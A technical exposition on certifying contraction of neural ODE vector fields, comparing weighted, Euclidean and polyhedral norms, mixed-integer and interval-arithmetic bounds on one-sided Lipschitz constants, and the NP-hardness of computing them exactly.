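Every Hurwitz matrix is contracting in some norm of the form $\sqrt{w^\top Pw}$, but $P$ may need off-diagonal entries. Aminzare and Sontag give the example of the matrix with rows $(1, 2)$ and $(-2, -3)$, for which no diagonal $P$ works because the first diagonal entry is positive. They also couple two copies of this stable system so that each coordinate is drawn towards its counterpart, with strength $1/4$ for the first coordinate and 3 for the second, and the combined system is unstable. No coupling of this kind could destabilise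 copies of a system that is contracting in a diagonally weighted norm.

### Pruning with a weighted norm

A diagonally weighted $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ norm never increases when a coordinate is set to zero. Deleting neuron $i$ leaves only separations with $w_i = 0$ and drops the $i$-th component of the velocity, and neither step can raise the logarithmic norm. The contraction certificate therefore still holds for the smaller network, with the same weights on the remaining neurons. This can fail for a general $P$, as it does for the matrix with rows $(1, 1)$ and $(-4, -3)$.

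Deleting a connection between two neurons cannot raise the logarithmic norm in weighted $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$, just as in the unweighted case. Weighted $\ell_2$ certificates can still depend on cancellation between connections, so deleting one may break them. Removing a neuron's self-inhibition raises its diagonal entry, which can break a certificate in any of these norms.

### An S-lemma for other norms

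The Euclidean upper bounds for one layer came from the S-lemma, which combines quadratic inequalities using nonnegative multipliers. Proskurnikov, Davydov and Bullo (2022), in *The Yakubovich S-Lemma Revisited*, proved a version for other norms by replacing the quadratic form $x^\top Px$ with the pairing $\langle Px, x \rangle$. Suppose one wants to show that $\langle P_0x, x \rangle \le 0$ whenever $\langle P_1x, x \rangle \le 0$. It is enough to find a multiplier $\tau \ge 0$ with $\mu(P_0 - \tau P_1) \le 0$, because subadditivity and Lumer's equality give

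$$\langle P_0x, x \rangle \le \langle (P_0 - \tau P_1)x, x \rangle + \tau\langle P_1x, x \rangle \le \mu(P_0 - \tau P_1)\,\|x\|^2 + \tau\langle P_1x, x \rangle.$$

In a fixed $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ norm, finding the best multipliers is a linear program.

To apply this to $dx/dt = Ex + G\sigma(Fx)$, stack the separation of the states and the difference in the neurons' outputs into one long vector. With a single neuron whose slopes lie in $[0, 1]$, the one-sided Lipschitz constant is at most $c$ if some $\tau \ge 0$ satisfies

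$$\mu\begin{pmatrix} E - cI & G \\ \tau F & -\tau \end{pmatrix} \le 0.$$

In $\ell_\infty$, the theorem also requires the absolute values in $F$ to sum to less than 1. With more neurons, each has its own multiplier. The test is exact in the Euclidean norm with one neuron, and in $\ell_1$ if $G$ and $F$ have no negative entries and $E$ has none off its diagonal. In other cases, the bound can be too large. In one of the paper's $\ell_1$ examples, the largest value of $\langle P_0x, x \rangle$ over unit vectors with $\langle P_1x, x \rangle \le 0.4$ is 1, but the lemma gives a bound of 1.4.

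With diagonal weights, the test in $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ reduces to an eigenvalue. The best constant it can certify is $\alpha(\hat E + |G|\,|F|)$, where the bars mean absolute values entry by entry. For a single layer, this constant is worse than the one from the two-corner lemma. The tanh layer built from $R$ with a unit leak has $E = -I$, $G = I$ and $F = R$, for which the formula gives 3 and the two-corner lemma gives $-1$. The test treats the neurons' outputs as separate coordinates, so each neuron's self-inhibition becomes a connection and loses its sign. The test is more useful when there are weight matrices on both sides of the activation, where the two-corner lemma does not apply. Proskurnikov and colleagues note that searching over general weights as well makes the problem non-convex.

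### Polyhedral norms

Stability with all neurons on does not guarantee that one norm works for all slope patterns. A small network shows how much depends on the kind of norm:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + \sigma(Wx), \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & g \\ -g & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad g > 0,$$

with slopes in $[0, 1]$. When both neurons are on, the network rotates separations and shrinks them at rate 1 in the Euclidean norm, for any $g$. When only one is on, nothing cancels the effect of its connection.

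Gokhale and colleagues use $g = 4$ to show that $W - I$ can be Lyapunov diagonally stable without the network contracting. They test a general $P$, with diagonal entries $p_{11}$ and $p_{22}$, on the two patterns with one neuron on. For arbitrary $g$, their calculation gives $p_{22} > \tfrac{g^2}{4}\,p_{11}$ and $p_{11} > \tfrac{g^2}{4}\,p_{22}$. These cannot both hold when $g \ge 2$. When $g < 2$, the plain Euclidean norm works.

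A norm whose unit ball is a polygon can go further. Such a norm is a maximum of absolute values of linear functions, and in higher dimensions it is called polyhedral. The $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms are examples, and more functions give more sides. For this network, take the largest of

$$|x_1|,\quad |x_2|,\quad \left|\tfrac49x_1 + x_2\right|,\quad \left|x_1 - \tfrac49x_2\right|,\quad \left|\tfrac23x_1 + \tfrac34x_2\right|,\quad \left|\tfrac34x_1 - \tfrac23x_2\right|.$$

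The norm's unit ball has twelve corners: $(1, 0)$, $(1, \tfrac49)$, $(\tfrac34, \tfrac23)$ and their rotations by 90°, 180° and 270°. The growth rate varies linearly along each side, so checking the corners is enough. For example, at $(1, \tfrac49)$ with the first neuron on, $x_1$ grows at rate $\tfrac49g$ before the leak. No other corner or slope pattern gives a higher rate, so the constant is $\tfrac49g - 1$, and the network contracts for $g < 2.25$. Converting back to $\ell_\infty$ introduces a factor of at most $13/9 \approx 1.44$.

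| Norm | Proves contraction for |
|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ with any diagonal weights | $g < 1$ |
| $\sqrt{w^\top Pw}$ with any $P$ | $g < 2$ |
| the twelve-sided polygon | $g < 2.25$ |
| best possible norm | $g <$ about 2.88 |

The last row comes from the worst sequence of slope patterns. The separation starts at $(0, 1)$, with only the first neuron on for a time $2.88/g$, then both on for $0.33/g$. Without the leak, this turns the separation by a right angle and makes it 3.05 times as long. The two steps then repeat, with the neurons exchanged each time. The leak offsets the growth only if $g$ is below about 2.88. Above that, some sequence of patterns makes separations grow without limit, so there is no norm in which all the patterns give contraction.

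Centorrino and colleagues call a norm logarithmically optimal for a family of matrices if the largest logarithmic norm in the family equals the largest spectral abscissa. When the weights are symmetric, some norms come arbitrarily close to this equality. Here no norm does, because all the matrices $DW$ have spectral abscissa 0, but their largest logarithmic norm is at least $0.347g$ for every choice of norm.

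Algorithms can build polyhedral norms automatically by following the corners of a trial polytope and adding new corners where trajectories leave it. *Polytope Lyapunov functions for stable and for stabilizable LSS* (2014) does this for systems that switch between linear equations, and computes upper and lower bounds on the worst growth rate. Its experiments reach dimension 10 for general matrices and 100 for systems that keep nonnegative states nonnegative. *Stability of linear systems with bounded switching intervals* (2022) notes that greater precision requires more corners, which slows the computation. According to *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* (2024), polyhedral norms can establish convergence in chemical reaction networks whatever the exact reaction rates.

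### Why an ideal norm can be hard to find

If no sequence of slope patterns makes separations grow as fast as $e^{ct}$, a norm with constant at most $c$ exists. One such norm defines the length of $w$ as the largest value that $e^{-ct}\|x(t)\|$ can reach, over all times $t \ge 0$ and all sequences of patterns, when $x$ starts at $w$. Holding one pattern for a time $h$ only fixes the beginning of the sequence, so it multiplies this length by at most $e^{ch}$. But computing the length of a single vector requires maximizing over infinitely many sequences.

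Gurvits and Olshevsky, in *On the NP-Hardness of Checking Matrix Polytope Stability and Continuous-Time Switching Stability*, proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given list of matrices has a norm in which all of them contract at some common positive rate. The problem remains NP-hard even when no matrix on the list makes Euclidean distances grow. Their proof encodes the search for the largest clique in a graph, meaning the largest set of vertices that are all joined to one another. The theorem concerns arbitrary lists, so it does not settle the question for the matrices $DA$ of a single layer, which share one weight matrix.

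Choosing a norm is still difficult when the search is limited to polyhedral norms, because there is no general way to tell in advance how many facets are enough. *Lower Bounds on Complexity of Lyapunov Functions for Switched Linear Systems* (Ahmadi and Jungers, 2015) covers the discrete-time version, where each step multiplies the state by one of several matrices. Every stable system of this kind has a polyhedral norm that proves its stability, but for any number $d$, there is a stable system of two $2 \times 2$ matrices that needs a norm with more than $d$ facets. In general, no computable function of the matrices' entries bounds the number of facets needed.

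## Vector fields with more than one layer

Most neural ODEs put at least one hidden layer between the state and its velocity. For the two-layer field

$$f(x) = \sigma\big(A_2\,\sigma(A_1x + b_1) + b_2\big),$$

the chain rule gives the Jacobian $D_2A_2D_1A_1$, where $D_1$ and $D_2$ hold the slopes of the two layers. With ordinary norms, one can bound each layer separately and multiply the results. Logarithmic norms do not allow this, so a field with hidden layers needs other methods.

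### Why logarithmic norms do not compose

For any $s > 0$, take

$$A = s\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = 2s^2\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The logarithmic norm of $A$ is 0 in $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$, while that of $A^2$ is $4s^2$ in all three. Since $s$ can be as large as we like, no formula that uses only the logarithmic norms of two matrices can bound the logarithmic norm of their product.

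The one-sided condition on the outer layer compares the difference between two outputs with the difference between the corresponding hidden states. How the distance between two trajectories changes depends on how their velocity difference aligns with the difference between their states. If the inner layer rotates or reverses the state difference, the outer layer's condition constrains the velocity difference along the wrong direction.

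Ordinary norms ignore direction, so they do compose:

$$\|D_2A_2D_1A_1\| \le \|A_2\|\,\|A_1\|.$$

*Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets* uses this product in $\ell_\infty$ for fields with one hidden layer. The bound is never negative. With $A_1 = I$, $A_2 = -I$ and slopes in $[m, 1]$, the Jacobian $-D_2D_1$ is diagonal, with entries between $-1$ and $-m^2$. The true constant is $-m^2$ in all three norms, but the product of the norms is 1. For a leaky ReLU with $m = 0.1$ and $T = 5$, the true constant gives a growth factor of 0.95, while the product gives 148. Multiplying the layers' worst-case logarithmic norms, $1$ and $-m$, would give $-m$, which overstates the field's contraction rate.

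### A bound for each entry of the Jacobian

With one hidden layer and no activation on the output, the model is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Ax + B\sigma(Cx + b).$$

Control engineers call this a Lur'e system. The state has $n$ coordinates and there are $p$ hidden neurons. The matrix $C$ now holds the weights into the hidden neurons, $B$ holds the weights out of them, and $A$ is a direct linear path around them. The Jacobian is $J = A + BDC$, with entries

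$$J_{ij} = a_{ij} + \sum_{k=1}^p b_{ik}c_{kj}\,d_k.$$

In a single layer, row $i$ contains only the slope $d_i$. With more layers, every slope can appear in every entry, so the two-corner lemma no longer applies.

Davydov and colleagues give a cheap bound that treats each entry separately. The largest possible sum in the formula for $J_{ij}$ has slope 1 wherever $b_{ik}c_{kj}$ is positive and slope $m$ wherever it is negative. The smallest sum has the slopes the other way round. Call these two sums $S^+_{ij}$ and $S^-_{ij}$. The matrix $F$ has the entries

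$$F_{ii} = a_{ii} + S^+_{ii}, \qquad F_{ij} = |a_{ij}| + \max\big(S^+_{ij},\,-S^-_{ij}\big) \quad (i \ne j).$$

Each diagonal entry of $F$ is at least $J_{ii}$, and each off-diagonal entry is at least $|J_{ij}|$. The $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ formulas increase with these quantities, so $\mu(J) \le \mu(F)$ in both norms, with or without diagonal weights. The best weights bring the bound down to the spectral abscissa $\alpha(F)$, or arbitrarily close to it. If $\alpha(F)$ is negative, the field contracts in a weighted $\ell_1$ norm and also in a weighted $\ell_\infty$ norm. Computing $F$ takes only a few matrix products, after splitting $B$ and $C$ into their positive and negative parts. (Keeping $a_{ij}$ inside the absolute value, as $\max(a_{ij} + S^+_{ij},\,-a_{ij} - S^-_{ij})$, is never worse and can be tighter.)

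The weakness of $F$ is that it chooses the slopes afresh for every entry, although a hidden neuron has only one slope at a time. Take the example matrix $R$ with rows $(-2, 1)$ and $(2, -3)$, and consider the field $-R\sigma(Rx)$ with slopes in $[0, 1]$. Its Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -4d_1 - 2d_2 & 2d_1 + 3d_2 \\ 4d_1 + 6d_2 & -2d_1 - 9d_2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad F = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 5 \\ 10 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

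The diagonal entries of $F$ are computed with both neurons off, and the off-diagonal entries with both on. The second row of $F$ gives a bound of 10, while the same row of $J$ contributes $2d_1 - 3d_2$, which is at most 2.

The single layer $\sigma(Rx)$ is the case $A = 0$, $B = I$, $C = R$. Here $F$ has rows $(0, 1)$ and $(2, 0)$, so the bound from $F$ in $\ell_\infty$ is 2, although the exact constant is 0. In $\ell_1$ the bound is also 2, which is exact. Because $\alpha(F)$ covers both norms, it can never be better than the less favourable of the two.

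### The exact maximum as a mixed-integer program

To keep the entries coupled, one has to maximise

$$J_{ii} + \sum_{j \ne i}|J_{ij}|$$

over all rows $i$ and all slopes together. A linear program cannot do this directly. It can keep an absolute value below a limit, because $|u| \le z$ means $u \le z$ and $-u \le z$. But here the goal is to make the absolute values large, and the condition $z \le |u|$ is not a set of linear inequalities that must all hold. It says that at least one of $z \le u$ and $z \le -u$ holds.

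Davydov and colleagues encode this choice with binary variables, which makes the problem a mixed-integer linear program. Its variables are the $p$ slopes $d_k$, a number $Z_{ij}$ that stands for $|J_{ij}|$, a switch $W_{ij}$ equal to 0 or 1 for each entry, and the value $y$ to maximise. For $i \ne j$ the constraints are

$$Z_{ij} \le J_{ij} + 2M_{ij}W_{ij}, \qquad Z_{ij} \le -J_{ij} + 2M_{ij}(1 - W_{ij}),$$

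where $M = |A| + |B|\,|C|$ is at least as large as $|J|$ in every entry. This is the "big-M" method. If $W_{ij} = 0$, the first constraint reads $Z_{ij} \le J_{ij}$, and the second is too loose to matter. If $W_{ij} = 1$, the roles are reversed. The solver picks the better switch, which gives $Z_{ij} = |J_{ij}|$.

The diagonal switches select a row:

$$y \le J_{ii} + \sum_{j \ne i} Z_{ij} + 2gW_{ii} \quad \text{for every } i, \qquad \sum_i W_{ii} = n - 1.$$

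Exactly one diagonal switch is 0, and only the row with that switch limits $y$, provided $g$ is large enough. Setting $g$ to the largest row sum of $M$ is always sufficient. Davydov and colleagues instead set $g$ to the norm of $A$ plus the norm of $BC$, which can be too small because terms in $BC$ may cancel. For example, with $A = 0$, $B$ with rows $(1, -1)$ and $(0, 0)$, and $C$ with rows $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 0.1)$, the true $\ell_\infty$ constant of the ReLU field is 1. Their choice gives $g = 0.1$, and the program returns 0.2, which is too small to be a valid bound.

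With fixed norm weights, each term $Z_{ij}$ is multiplied by $\eta_j/\eta_i$, and $g$ becomes the largest weighted row sum. The $\ell_1$ case uses the same program with the matrices transposed. Solvers branch on the switches while keeping an upper bound on the optimum, so even a run that stops early gives a valid certificate.

For $-R\sigma(Rx)$, the three methods give very different bounds in $\ell_\infty$:

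| Method | Bound on the constant | Growth factor allowed by $T = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| product of norms | 25 | about $7 \times 10^{10}$ |
| matrix $F$ | 10 | about 22,000 |
| mixed-integer program | 2 | 7.4 |

The program is practical even by hand when the state has few coordinates. Fix the signs $s_j = \pm1$ of the off-diagonal entries in row $i$, and set $s_i = 1$. The row's value is then linear in the slopes, so each slope goes to one end of its interval, and the maximum for the row is

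$$\max_s\ \Big[\sum_j a_{ij}s_j + \sum_k \phi\Big(b_{ik}\sum_j c_{kj}s_j\Big)\Big], \qquad \phi(u) = \max(u, mu).$$

Each row has $2^{n-1}$ sign patterns, however many hidden neurons the field has. With ten state coordinates, that makes 512 patterns per row.

An activation on the output is easy to handle in $\ell_\infty$ because it multiplies each row of the Jacobian by a single slope. A constant $c$ without the outer activation stays $c$ if $c \ge 0$ and becomes $mc$ if $c < 0$. In the example with $A_1 = I$ and $A_2 = -I$, the constant is $-m$ without the outer activation and $-m^2$ with it.

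### When the program's value is exact

The program maximises over all slope patterns, and some of them may never occur. Its value equals the field's one-sided Lipschitz constant if $Cx$ can take every value in $\mathbb R^p$. This requires $C$ to have full rank and at most as many hidden neurons as states. Davydov and colleagues print the inequality the other way round, asking for at least as many hidden neurons as states, but that condition is not sufficient. With one state and two hidden neurons, take

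$$A = 0, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The field is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) = 0$, so its constant is 0. The program returns 1 because it switches one neuron on and the other off, a combination that no input produces.

Most hidden layers are wider than the state, so the program usually gives only an upper bound for a particular network. The bound still equals the worst case over all biases. Near $x = 0$, the biases alone decide which ReLU neurons are on, so every on/off pattern occurs for some choice of biases. In the example, the biases 0 and $-1$ give $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$, which has slope 1 between 0 and 1.

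### Choosing the norm's weights at the same time

Davydov and colleagues left open how to choose the norm's diagonal weights while solving this program. Later work has made progress on related problems. The non-Euclidean S-lemma of Proskurnikov and colleagues gives conditions for Lur'e systems in weighted norms, but these conditions can be much too strict. Gokhale and colleagues optimise the norm as part of their test, but only among weighted Euclidean norms.

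For a fixed target $b$, each slope pattern puts linear inequalities on the weights, so the suitable weights still form a convex cone. One can find weights for a few patterns by linear programming, then solve the mixed-integer program to find a pattern that violates the target, add it to the linear program, and repeat. There are finitely many patterns, so the procedure ends with either valid weights or a proof that no weights reach $b$. An outer bisection finds the smallest $b$ that some weights reach. The number of rounds may grow exponentially, so the method is not guaranteed to be efficient.

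For $-R\sigma(Rx)$, two patterns determine the best weights, which are in the ratio $\sqrt3$ to 2 and lower the constant from 2 to $2\sqrt3 - 2 \approx 1.46$. The best weights for $F$ only lower its bound from 10 to 7.07.

### The Euclidean norm

The Euclidean constant of $-R\sigma(Rx)$ is much smaller, 0.201, with the first neuron off and the second on. Euclidean distances therefore grow by a factor of at most 1.22 by $T = 1$. Converting this bound to $\ell_\infty$ gives a factor of 1.73, far below the 7.4 obtained directly from the $\ell_\infty$ constant.

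For larger networks, Guglielmi and colleagues extend their gradient search to any number of layers. The function to maximise is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of

$$D_kA_kD_{k-1}A_{k-1}\cdots D_1A_1.$$

Let $x$ be its unit eigenvector. A forward pass sends $x$ through the layers and records the change in the inputs to each layer. A backward pass sends $x$ through the transposed layers:

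$$z_i = A_iD_{i-1}A_{i-1}\cdots D_1A_1x, \qquad w_i = A_{i+1}^\top D_{i+1}\cdots A_k^\top D_kx, \qquad w_k = x.$$

The derivative of the eigenvalue with respect to a neuron's slope is the product of that neuron's entries in $z_i$ and $w_i$, the same calculation as in backpropagation. The search raises slopes with a positive product and lowers those with a negative one, keeping them within $[m, 1]$. The derivative needed for the Newton step towards the critical slope is the sum of these products over the neurons in all layers whose slope is $m$.

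The logarithmic norm is convex in the slopes of each layer when the slopes in the other layers are fixed, so some corner still attains the maximum. But each slope's product now depends on the slopes in the other layers, so the shortcut of setting every slope according to the sign of its product can lower the logarithmic norm if applied to all layers at once. Changing one layer at a time avoids this.

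The search finds local maxima, which may not be global. For the field $-R\sigma(Rx)$ there are two, 0.201 and 0.162, and stopping at the lower one would understate the constant. De Marinis and colleagues use the same worst-case constant for two-layer fields, so any guarantee for such a field depends on the search having found the global maximum.

For one hidden layer, matrix inequalities give a valid upper bound. The test of Gokhale and colleagues covers $Ax + B\sigma(Cx)$ directly. In the plain Euclidean norm, with slopes in $[0, 1]$ and a positive multiplier for each hidden neuron on the diagonal of $Q$, it reduces to

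$$c_2 \le \lambda_{\max}\Big(\frac{A + A^\top}{2} + \frac14\,(B + C^\top Q)\,Q^{-1}(B + C^\top Q)^\top\Big).$$

Choosing $Q = I$ gives $c_2 \le \mu_2(A) + \tfrac14\|B + C^\top\|_2^2$. If $B = -C^\top$ and $A = 0$, the bound is 0, so the flow of $-C^\top\sigma(Cx + b)$ never increases Euclidean distances, whatever the weights. The field $-R\sigma(Rx)$ is close to this form because $R$ is nearly symmetric. Its best multipliers are both 1 and give a bound of exactly 0.25, which is above the true constant of 0.201. The same kind of bound was exact for the single layer $\sigma(Rx)$.

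### What a direct path restores

Without the term $Ax$, contraction faces the same two obstacles as in a single layer without a leak. First, if the activation's slope can be 0, the worst-case constant over all slope patterns cannot be negative in any norm, because one pattern has every hidden neuron off. A particular field can still contract if that pattern never occurs. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ equals $-x$, so its constant is $-1$. Second, if there are fewer hidden neurons than states, some direction $v$ satisfies $Cv = 0$, and trajectories that start $v$ apart never approach each other, whatever the activation.

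A skip connection, which lets the state reach the output without passing through the hidden layer, removes both obstacles. The matrix $A$ enters the Jacobian by addition, and logarithmic norms handle sums well:

$$\mu(A + BDC) \le \mu(A) + \|B\|\,\|C\|.$$

These bounds keep the sign of $\mu(A)$, so even the crude product of norms can prove contraction if $\mu(A)$ is negative enough. A leak $A = -\gamma I$ shifts the logarithmic norm by exactly $-\gamma$, so with a better bound on the hidden part, a weaker leak is enough to prove contraction. For example, the field $-\gamma x - R\sigma(Rx)$ contracts in $\ell_\infty$ if $\gamma > 2$, but the matrix $F$ with equal weights can prove this only for $\gamma > 10$, and the product of norms only for $\gamma > 25$.

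Another way to keep the sign is for the model to follow several single-layer fields one after another, instead of one multilayer field. Their rates then add up over time with their signs intact.

### How hard the exact constant is

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* shows that computing the ordinary Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network exactly is NP-hard in all three norms, even with one hidden layer.

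With two hidden layers, even approximating the Lipschitz constant is hard. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) ruled out good polynomial-time approximations in $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$, assuming the exponential time hypothesis. *Parameterized Hardness* shows that approximation within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. The proof reduces from the problem of deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever has a positive output. Passing that output through one more ReLU gives a network that is zero everywhere if the answer is no and has a positive Lipschitz constant if the answer is yes, so approximating the constant within any factor would decide the problem.

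Depth makes the problem hard even with a single input. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) uses the tent function $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$, which folds the interval $[0, 1]$ in half. Composing it $n$ times takes about $n$ narrow layers but splits the interval into $2^n$ pieces. This makes it possible to encode MAX-2SAT, the problem of satisfying as many two-variable logical clauses as possible. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the Lipschitz constant within a factor below $22/21$.

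These theorems say nothing directly about one-sided constants, but they carry over by a short argument, which is an inference from them. Let $g$ be a ReLU network with a single output, and give the state an extra coordinate $y$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 0, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = g(x).$$

The only nonzero row of the Jacobian contains the gradient $\nabla g$, with a zero on the diagonal. Hence

$$\mu_\infty = \|\nabla g\|_1, \qquad \mu_1 = \|\nabla g\|_\infty, \qquad \mu_2 = \tfrac12\|\nabla g\|_2.$$

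The largest values of $\|\nabla g\|_1$, $\|\nabla g\|_\infty$ and $\|\nabla g\|_2$ are the ordinary Lipschitz constants of $g$ in $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, respectively. So the one-sided constant of this field is the ordinary constant of $g$, or half of it in $\ell_2$, and is just as hard to compute. If a leak $-\gamma$ is added to every coordinate, the field is contracting exactly when the one-sided constant is below $\gamma$, so deciding contraction is NP-hard with one hidden layer. With two hidden layers and no leak, even deciding whether any two trajectories ever move apart is NP-hard. The single-input result applies to deep fields with only two state coordinates.

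The worst-case constant over all slope patterns is no easier to compute in general. For the field above with one hidden layer, the $\ell_\infty$ version requires finding the largest $\ell_1$ norm among all sums $\sum_k d_kb_kc_k$, where $b_k$ is now the output weight of hidden neuron $k$ and $c_k$ is its vector of input weights. These sums form a zonotope, and *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (2021) proves that this maximisation is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm that always matches the mixed-integer program would imply P = NP.

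The same paper points to an efficient approximation, since the maximisation is equivalent to computing a matrix norm that semidefinite programming overestimates by a factor of less than 1.783. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (2022) applies this relaxation to ordinary Lipschitz constants. It replaces each sign $\pm1$ with a unit vector and each product of two signs with an inner product. Again by inference, the relaxation can also bound a one-sided $\ell_\infty$ constant $c$. Adding a large enough number $\gamma$ to the diagonal ensures that no diagonal entry of the Jacobian is negative. Every row value is then an ordinary sum of absolute values, and the factor applies to $c + \gamma$. The error in $c$ can therefore reach $0.783\,(c + \gamma)$, so the bound may not be negative even when $c$ is slightly negative.

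If a ReLU field has one hidden layer and its state has few coordinates, one can still find the true constant by listing all regions where the field is linear and computing the logarithmic norm in each. This works even when the hidden layer is too wide for the mixed-integer program to be exact. With $n$ coordinates and $p$ hidden neurons there are on the order of $p^n$ regions, about a million for three coordinates and 100 neurons. *Parameterized Hardness* shows that, for ordinary Lipschitz constants, such enumeration is essentially the best possible method under the exponential time hypothesis.

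The paper also identifies an easier class of networks, those whose weights after the first layer are all nonnegative, which makes the output a convex function of the input. For a network in this class with $d$ inputs, $2d$ linear programs give the ordinary $\ell_1$ constant and $2^d$ give the ordinary $\ell_\infty$ constant, at any depth. By the formulas above, these constants also give the one-sided constants of the field $(0, g(x))$ when $g$ is in this class, but not those of fields in which every coordinate feeds back into the others.

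## Tighter constants on a limited region

The worst-case constant allows every slope between $m$ and 1, at every neuron and at all times. Trajectories that start close to one image visit only a small part of the state space, and many slopes barely vary there. A constant computed for that region can be far lower than the worst-case one, and can be negative even when the worst-case one is not. But it holds only while the trajectories stay in the region, which must be proved separately.

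### From a box of states to slopes

If each coordinate $x_j$ lies in a known interval, the input $u_i$ to neuron $i$ is largest when the coordinates with positive weights are at their upper ends and those with negative weights are at their lower ends. It is smallest in the opposite case. If every interval has half-width $r$, the input stays within $r\sum_j |a_{ij}|$ of its value at the midpoints.

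Over an interval of inputs, the smallest tanh slope is at the end farther from zero. The largest slope is 1 if the interval contains zero, and otherwise it is the slope at the other end. A ReLU neuron has slope 1 if its interval is entirely positive and 0 if it is entirely negative. It keeps the full slope range $[0, 1]$ only when the interval contains zero.

Take the layer $\tanh(Rx)$, where $R$ has rows $(-2, 1)$ and $(2, -3)$, on the box where both coordinates lie between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. The inputs stay within 0.3 and 0.5 of zero, so the slopes lie in $[0.915, 1]$ and $[0.786, 1]$. Inserting these intervals in the earlier formulas, and checking the four corners in $\ell_2$, gives much lower constants:

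| Norm | Constant for all states | Constant on the box |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 2 | 0.170 |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.303 | −0.823 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0 | −0.786 |

In $\ell_\infty$, distances now shrink to at most $e^{-0.786} \approx 0.46$ of their initial values by $T = 1$, while the global constant only rules out growth.

### Interval Jacobians for deeper fields

For a field with hidden layers, Davydov (2025), in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, gives an algorithm that encloses all Jacobians on a box:

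1. Propagate the box through the network. Each layer's weights turn a box into intervals for the neurons' inputs, and an increasing activation maps the ends of these intervals to the ends of the next box.
2. Convert each input interval into a slope interval.
3. Start with the identity matrix and multiply it from the left by the first weight matrix, the first slope matrix, the second weight matrix and so on, keeping a lower and an upper bound for every entry.

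The product of two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints, and intervals are added endpoint by endpoint. This gives an interval matrix, which has a range for each entry and contains the Jacobian at every state in the box. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026) uses such an enclosure to certify ordinary Lipschitz constants on boxes. *ExLipBaB* (2026) does the same for piecewise linear networks, where only neurons whose slope is undecided contribute intervals.

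In $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$, the largest logarithmic norm over an interval matrix equals the logarithmic norm of a single matrix, much like the earlier $F$. Each diagonal entry of this matrix is the upper end of its interval, and each off-diagonal entry is the largest absolute value in its interval. Some matrix in the interval matrix attains this value, so it is exact for the interval matrix.

It need not be exact for the network, because the entries of the interval matrix vary independently. For $\tanh(Rx)$ on the box above, the second row has the intervals $[1.573, 2]$ and $[-3, -2.359]$, which give $-2.359 + 2 = -0.359$. The true value is $-0.786$, since both entries contain the same slope. In $\ell_1$ the interval calculation is exact here, because the entries in a column have different slopes. For a single layer, applying the row formula directly with the local slopes is therefore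 better. The mixed-integer program for one hidden layer also accepts a separate slope interval for each neuron.

This loss, known as the dependency problem, varies with how an expression is written. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, give an example from norms that vary with the state. The expressions $\theta^2J + J\theta^2 + 2\theta v + \theta^2$ and $2\theta\,(v + \theta(J + \tfrac12))$ are equal. For $\theta$ in $[0.5, 1]$, $v$ in $[-2, -1.5]$ and $J$ in $[-1, 1]$, interval arithmetic bounds the first above by 1.5 and the second by 0. Only the second bound proves that the quantity is never positive.

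### The Euclidean norm over an interval matrix

In $\ell_2$, convexity puts the maximum at a corner of the interval matrix, but an $n \times n$ interval matrix has up to $2^{n^2}$ corners. Harapanahalli and colleagues need only $2^n$ of them, using a result that Jiri Rohn published in 1994. Let $A_c$ hold the midpoints of the intervals and $\Delta$ their half-widths. Then the largest logarithmic norm is

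$$\max_s\ \mu_2(A_c + S\Delta S),$$

where $s$ runs over all vectors with entries $\pm1$ and $S$ is the diagonal matrix with $s$ on its diagonal.

The proof replaces a choice for every entry by a choice for every coordinate. For any matrix $A$ in the interval and any unit vector $v$,

$$v^\top Av = v^\top A_cv + v^\top(A - A_c)v \le v^\top A_cv + |v|^\top\Delta|v|,$$

where $|v|$ contains the absolute values of the entries of $v$. If $s$ contains their signs, then $|v| = Sv$, and the right-hand side equals $v^\top(A_c + S\Delta S)v$. No matrix in the interval can therefore exceed the maximum over $s$. Each matrix $A_c + S\Delta S$ itself lies in the interval, so the maximum is exact.

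For ten coordinates this means 1,024 eigenvalue problems instead of more than $10^{30}$. The vectors $s$ and $-s$ give the same matrix, so 512 are enough. The problems are independent, so a graphics processor can solve them in parallel. The number of problems still doubles with each added coordinate, so the method is not practical for a state with 784 pixels.

Davydov uses a test that needs less computation, only a single eigenvalue. It bounds each entry of the symmetric part by an interval, then builds one matrix with the intervals' upper ends on the diagonal and their largest absolute values elsewhere. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is an upper bound on $\mu_2$ over the whole box. The test does not account for cancellation between entries, and Harapanahalli and colleagues show how loose this can make the bound. The $n \times n$ matrix with every entry equal to $-1$ has $\mu_2 = 0$,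 but the test gives $n - 2$.

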